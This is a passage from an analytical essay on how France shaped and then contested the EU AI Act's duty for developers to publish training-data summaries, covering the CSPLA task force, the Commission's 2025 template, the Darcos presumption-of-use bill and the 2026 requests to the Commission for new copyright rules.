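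Some other parts of the deal resemble French demands. Providers can use codes of practice to show that they comply, and the Commission cannot fine them in the first year, which is similar to the three governments' proposal to begin without sanctions. The easier terms for small companies are close to what Le Grip had asked for in the National Assembly. But Germany, Italy and much of the industry wanted similar things, so these terms cannot be attributed to France alone. The main French demands failed, as the duties are binding, the summary is public, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which is more than the Parliament had proposed.

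The evidence about the Culture Ministry is thinner. Bertuzzi reported on the day of the vote that it had opposed the economy ministry's critical position because it wanted to protect rightsholders, and that the Interior Ministry had also opposed it because it was satisfied with the exceptions for the police. His report is the most direct evidence that the Culture Ministry argued against Le Maire's ministry, but he named no source and gave no dates, and the disagreement was about whether to accept the whole deal. The Culture Ministry's opposition may have helped persuade the government to give way, although the loss of Germany as an ally would be enough to explain that.

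No known document connects the Culture Ministry with the phrase about copyright holders in recital 107, and others wanted the phrase too. The Parliament had introduced the disclosure duty, and GESAC, the European group of authors' societies, had campaigned for transparency, as IMRO's *AI Act definitive text endorsed by EU Member States* recounts from the rightsholders' side.

French authors continued to blame the economy minister. In her written question of May 2024, Blanc, an MP for the far-right National Rally, relayed complaints from the SACD, a society of authors for stage and screen, that Le Maire wanted both to avoid regulating AI and to weaken copyright. She added that no other member state had supported this position. That is wrong about the wider dispute over AI models, in which Germany and Italy had taken France's side until the last week. She may have been right about copyright,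 since no other government is on record as backing the third-party scheme, though governments rarely publish what they say in such negotiations. Blanc never received an answer, because her question lapsed on 11 June when the parliamentary term ended.

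## How the duty has been applied and contested, 2024 to 2026

Article 53 left the AI Office to decide how much a "sufficiently detailed summary" should contain, and the Culture Ministry started preparing a French answer before the Council had adopted the law. On 12 April 2024, Olivier Japiot, who chaired the ministry's advisory council, the CSPLA, wrote to Alexandra Bensamoun that the minister wanted to know how far the duty went and what information rightsholders in each cultural sector needed. Bensamoun had sat on both expert groups formed in 2023. She worked with Lionel Ferreira of the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, and Frédéric Pascal, a professor of applied mathematics.

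*Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation* (Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal, 2024) proposed a template that France could promote in Brussels. Its three authors were solely responsible for the content, so it was not ministry policy. Mistral, Google, Microsoft, Numeum and departments of the economy ministry contributed. Thomas Courbe, head of the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, represented France on the European AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act. He told *Le Monde* in June 2024 that proposals from the CSPLA, the Culture Ministry's advisory body on copyright, would inform French positions.

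### What the CSPLA wanted developers to publish

The task force started from the purpose in recital 107, which is to help rightsholders enforce their rights. It considered a summary detailed enough if rightsholders could tell from it whether a developer had used their works. How much a developer had to publish would depend on the type of content.

For works in the public domain or under a free licence, the developer would only have to provide general information, such as website domain names and any available identifiers. For licensed works, the task force accepted that the partners' names and the terms were trade secrets, so the developer would only have to state whether it had licensing agreements and in which sector.

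Everything else needed much more detail, because it was the most likely to include pirated material. The developer would list every web address it had collected pages from, with the date of collection. It would name each third-party dataset, explain how it had checked that the collection was lawful, and give identifiers such as ISBNs where they existed. A developer that could not separate free works from the rest of a dataset would have to treat the whole dataset as protected.

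With such a summary, the Paris publisher could have searched for its web address and used the date to check whether the copying came after its 2022 opt-out. It could also have searched for the addresses of known pirate libraries or the ISBNs of its dozen novels.

Some developers argued that they only had to name their main datasets, and that a list of web addresses would reveal a trade secret. The task force answered, as COMMUNIA had in January, that developers must disclose everything they had collected but can keep secret how they filtered it and prepared it for training. A list of everything a developer collected does not show competitors what remained after filtering.

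The list would therefore include works that the developer had discarded before training. The task force accepted this and expected developers to prove, if challenged, that they had not used a listed work. The difference between collecting a work and training on it matters less for copyright than it seems, because a developer makes its first copy when it collects a page.

Bensamoun and colleagues also doubted that much of this information legally counted as a trade secret. The EU directive on trade secrets covers information only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been protected by reasonable steps on its owner's part. They thought a developer could hardly claim this for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive itself is not secret, but a developer's selection from it could still qualify. They also pointed out that under French law nobody can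 invoke trade secrecy against a court or an authority that is using its powers of investigation.

The task force's reading of the word "summary" is less convincing. It argued that a summary may leave out techniques but not content, and that billions of lines would be no obstacle for companies used to data on that scale. But recital 107 allows developers to describe their other sources in prose, which would be unnecessary if they had to list every address. The task force had a stronger argument about recital 108, which spares the AI Office a work-by-work check but does not limit what a developer can be expected to list.

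The report also covered what a rightsholder could do after reading a summary. The task force had seen evidence that when rightsholders asked about suspected copying, developers demanded the titles of the works and the places where the developers had allegedly obtained them, which the Paris publisher could not supply. But developers could hardly answer vague requests from millions of people. The task force wanted every summary to name a contact point, so that rightsholders and developers could exchange further details under a confidentiality agreement.

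If that failed, the rightsholder could complain to the AI Office, which would make the developer prove that it had not used the work. A national authority might take over some of these cases. France had proposed a similar third party in January 2024, but as a replacement for a public summary rather than an addition to it. The legal basis for this procedure is doubtful. The task force relied on a general right to complain to market surveillance authorities, but for general-purpose models, the Act gives an express right of complaint only to companies that build products on them.

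### What the Commission required

The Commission issued its template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. Developers whose models were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

| | CSPLA task force, December 2024 | Commission's template, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped websites | Every web address, unless the content is free to use | The top 10 per cent of domain names by volume of content; for small companies, 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer |
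| Date of collection | For each address | An overall period |
| Datasets from third parties | Names, checks on legality, and identifiers such as ISBNs where they exist | Names of large public datasets, and of private ones if they are publicly known; a general description of the others |
| Licensed works | Whether licences exist, and in which sector | Whether licences exist, and for which type of content, such as text or images |
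| User data | Whether the developer keeps prompts and trains on them | Whether it trains on user data, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | The datasets and the models that generated them | The models that generated the data |
| Opt-outs | The method used for each dataset | A general description of the measures taken |

The largest difference concerns the web. A few big sites supply most of the text online, so a list of a tenth of the domains may cover most of a developer's data. The Paris publisher's site would probably be left out, and so would most authors' blogs. A pirate library with millions of books might be listed if the developer had scraped it. A collection like Books3 would be named only if it made up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its type, and the publisher would still have to find out which books were in it.

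However, the Commission required developers to name websites as well as datasets, despite what they had asked of the CSPLA on trade secrets. The French report may have influenced this decision, but rightsholders' organisations across Europe wanted the same thing.

A code of practice had appeared two weeks earlier, on 10 July. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to adopt a copyright policy and not to bypass paywalls or similar barriers when they collect web pages. Their crawlers must skip websites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistently infringing copyright. They must also obey robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages to leave alone, and respect other suitable machine-readable opt-outs. Signatories also promise to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works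 and to name a contact for rightsholders' complaints. Mistral, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

Several of these commitments match the CSPLA's proposals, especially the contact point and the exclusion of pirate sites. The task force had also wanted a commitment to check third-party datasets, but the final code doesn't contain one. This is a serious gap for the Paris publisher, whose novels probably reached the developer through such a dataset.

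Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from developers, and the Commission has been able to fine them. A developer now risks a fine if it publishes no summary of its training data, or a misleading one. But even when a developer fills in the Commission's template properly, a publisher may still be unable to tell whether its novels were used.

### From disclosure to a presumption of use

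By then the French debate had shifted from what developers must publish to who must prove what in court. In June 2025 Dati and Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs at the economy ministry, opened talks between developers and rightsholders. The two ministries jointly ran the talks, which ended that autumn without an agreement on payment. Bensamoun had meanwhile led the legal half of another CSPLA mission, on paying for cultural content, and suggested a presumption of use.

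Laure Darcos, a centre-right senator, turned the idea into a single-article bill, which the Senate adopted unanimously in April 2026. Under the text quoted in Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026), the court in a civil dispute would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if any indication from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The provider could rebut the presumption by proving that it had not used the work.

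Under such a rule, a chatbot's ability to describe minor characters from a dozen of the Paris publisher's novels might be enough to make it plausible that the developer had used them, and a long passage reproduced word for word almost certainly would be. The presumption would also make the Commission's thin summaries more useful. If a developer named a pirate library among its sources, the burden would shift to the developer to show that it had not copied the publisher's books.

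But the presumption applies only to whether a developer used a work, not to whether that use infringed copyright. The developer could still raise other defences, for example that it made the copy before the opt-out or in the United States.

Opponents focused on the burden of proof. An opinion piece, Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), argued that the bill would require developers to prove they had not used a work, which it called impossible, and that it would multiply lawsuits and penalise French AI. Two years earlier, the CSPLA task force had made the opposite complaint, that the burden on rightsholders was insurmountable. Developers are better placed than rightsholders to meet the burden, because they can keep records of what they collect and search them for a title. This is harder for material from the open web, where extracts from a novel appear on many pages without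 the title or the author's name. The objection would be justified unless courts accepted a reasonable search as proof.

Digital industry representatives also warned that some models could leave France, but Boero (2026), in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, noted that they gave no example. According to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026), an automated summary of reporting by the news site Next, Arthur Mensch of Mistral opposed the bill on LinkedIn on grounds of technological sovereignty, industrial competitiveness and defence, and preferred a tax. AFNUM, a trade body for the digital industry, urged the two sides to negotiate rather than go to court.

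Barrot and Le Maire had made much the same argument in 2023, without the reference to defence. It has the same weakness here, because the bill would apply to OpenAI as well as Mistral. But a French company may be easier to sue in Paris, and it has fewer options for leaving the market.

The tax was a more significant offer because it would pay creators without anyone having to establish which works a developer had used, which would remove much of the commercial reason for disclosure. A publisher would receive a share of a common fund, but it would not learn how developers had used its novels and could not refuse that use.

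### The bill in the National Assembly

The National Assembly, the lower house, ran out of time to debate the bill in June, as Luce Burnod of the trade news service Satellifacts reported in *Assemblée nationale* (2026). In July the government wanted technology companies and rightsholders to resume talks on AI, copyright and payment, according to Satellifacts' *IA* (2026).

The Socialist group then put the bill on the agenda for 19 November, a day reserved for the group's proposals. Such sittings end at midnight, so opponents can block a bill near the bottom of the list by prolonging the debates before it. Two days before the sitting, the bill slipped to seventh place on the list (Burnod, *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur*, 2026). On 18 November, the cultural affairs committee adopted a compromise amendment (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026). If the Assembly had passed an amended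 text, the bill would have had to return to the Senate.

Burnod (2026), in *PPL Darcos*, reported that first the group of Macron's party and then the National Rally had tried to slow the bill down, the National Rally with a series of sub-amendments. The sitting on 19 November ended before the deputies could examine the bill, as Journal du Net reported the next day, so they neither adopted nor rejected it.

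Members of both groups had earlier sided with authors, in the Renaissance bill of September 2023 and in Blanc's written question of May 2024.

### The request to the Commission

The European Commission consulted until 3 November on possible copyright measures, including rules on the use of protected content in AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). On 17 November, Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported that eleven governments wanted new legislation.

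French rightsholders were not sure their own government would join the request. Burnod (2026) reported in *IA et droit d'auteur* that on 19 November their representatives pressed Macron, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu and Culture Minister Catherine Pégard to support it. At that point Burnod expected twelve countries to sign.

The number of governments backing the initiative had grown to fifteen, including France, when the EU's culture ministers met in Brussels the next day, according to *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hesse, 2026). The governments asked the Commission to propose a law as soon as possible to ensure fair payment for rightsholders when AI companies used their works. Wolfram Weimer, the German minister who led the initiative, also called for more transparency about training data and better ways to enforce existing rights. AI companies were to keep lawful access to protected content.

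France, which had looked for allies against the public summary in early 2024, was now supporting a German initiative for stronger copyright. This was a real change, but the government gave up little by joining. The request created no obligations for developers, and a European law would take years and apply to Mistral's competitors as well. The Darcos bill could have affected French court cases much sooner. Neither the request nor the call for talks in July committed the government to a presumption of use.

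On 3 December thirteen countries, again led by Germany, called for a revision of EU copyright rules to make AI companies pay creators, according to Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026). France supported the November request, but that does not establish whether it was one of the thirteen. Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026) reports that they asked the Commission to consider a statutory right to payment for creators whose works are used to develop AI. Payments that depended on whose works a developer had used would require a far more detailed list than the Commission's template provides, though a flat levy, like the tax Mensch prefers, would not.
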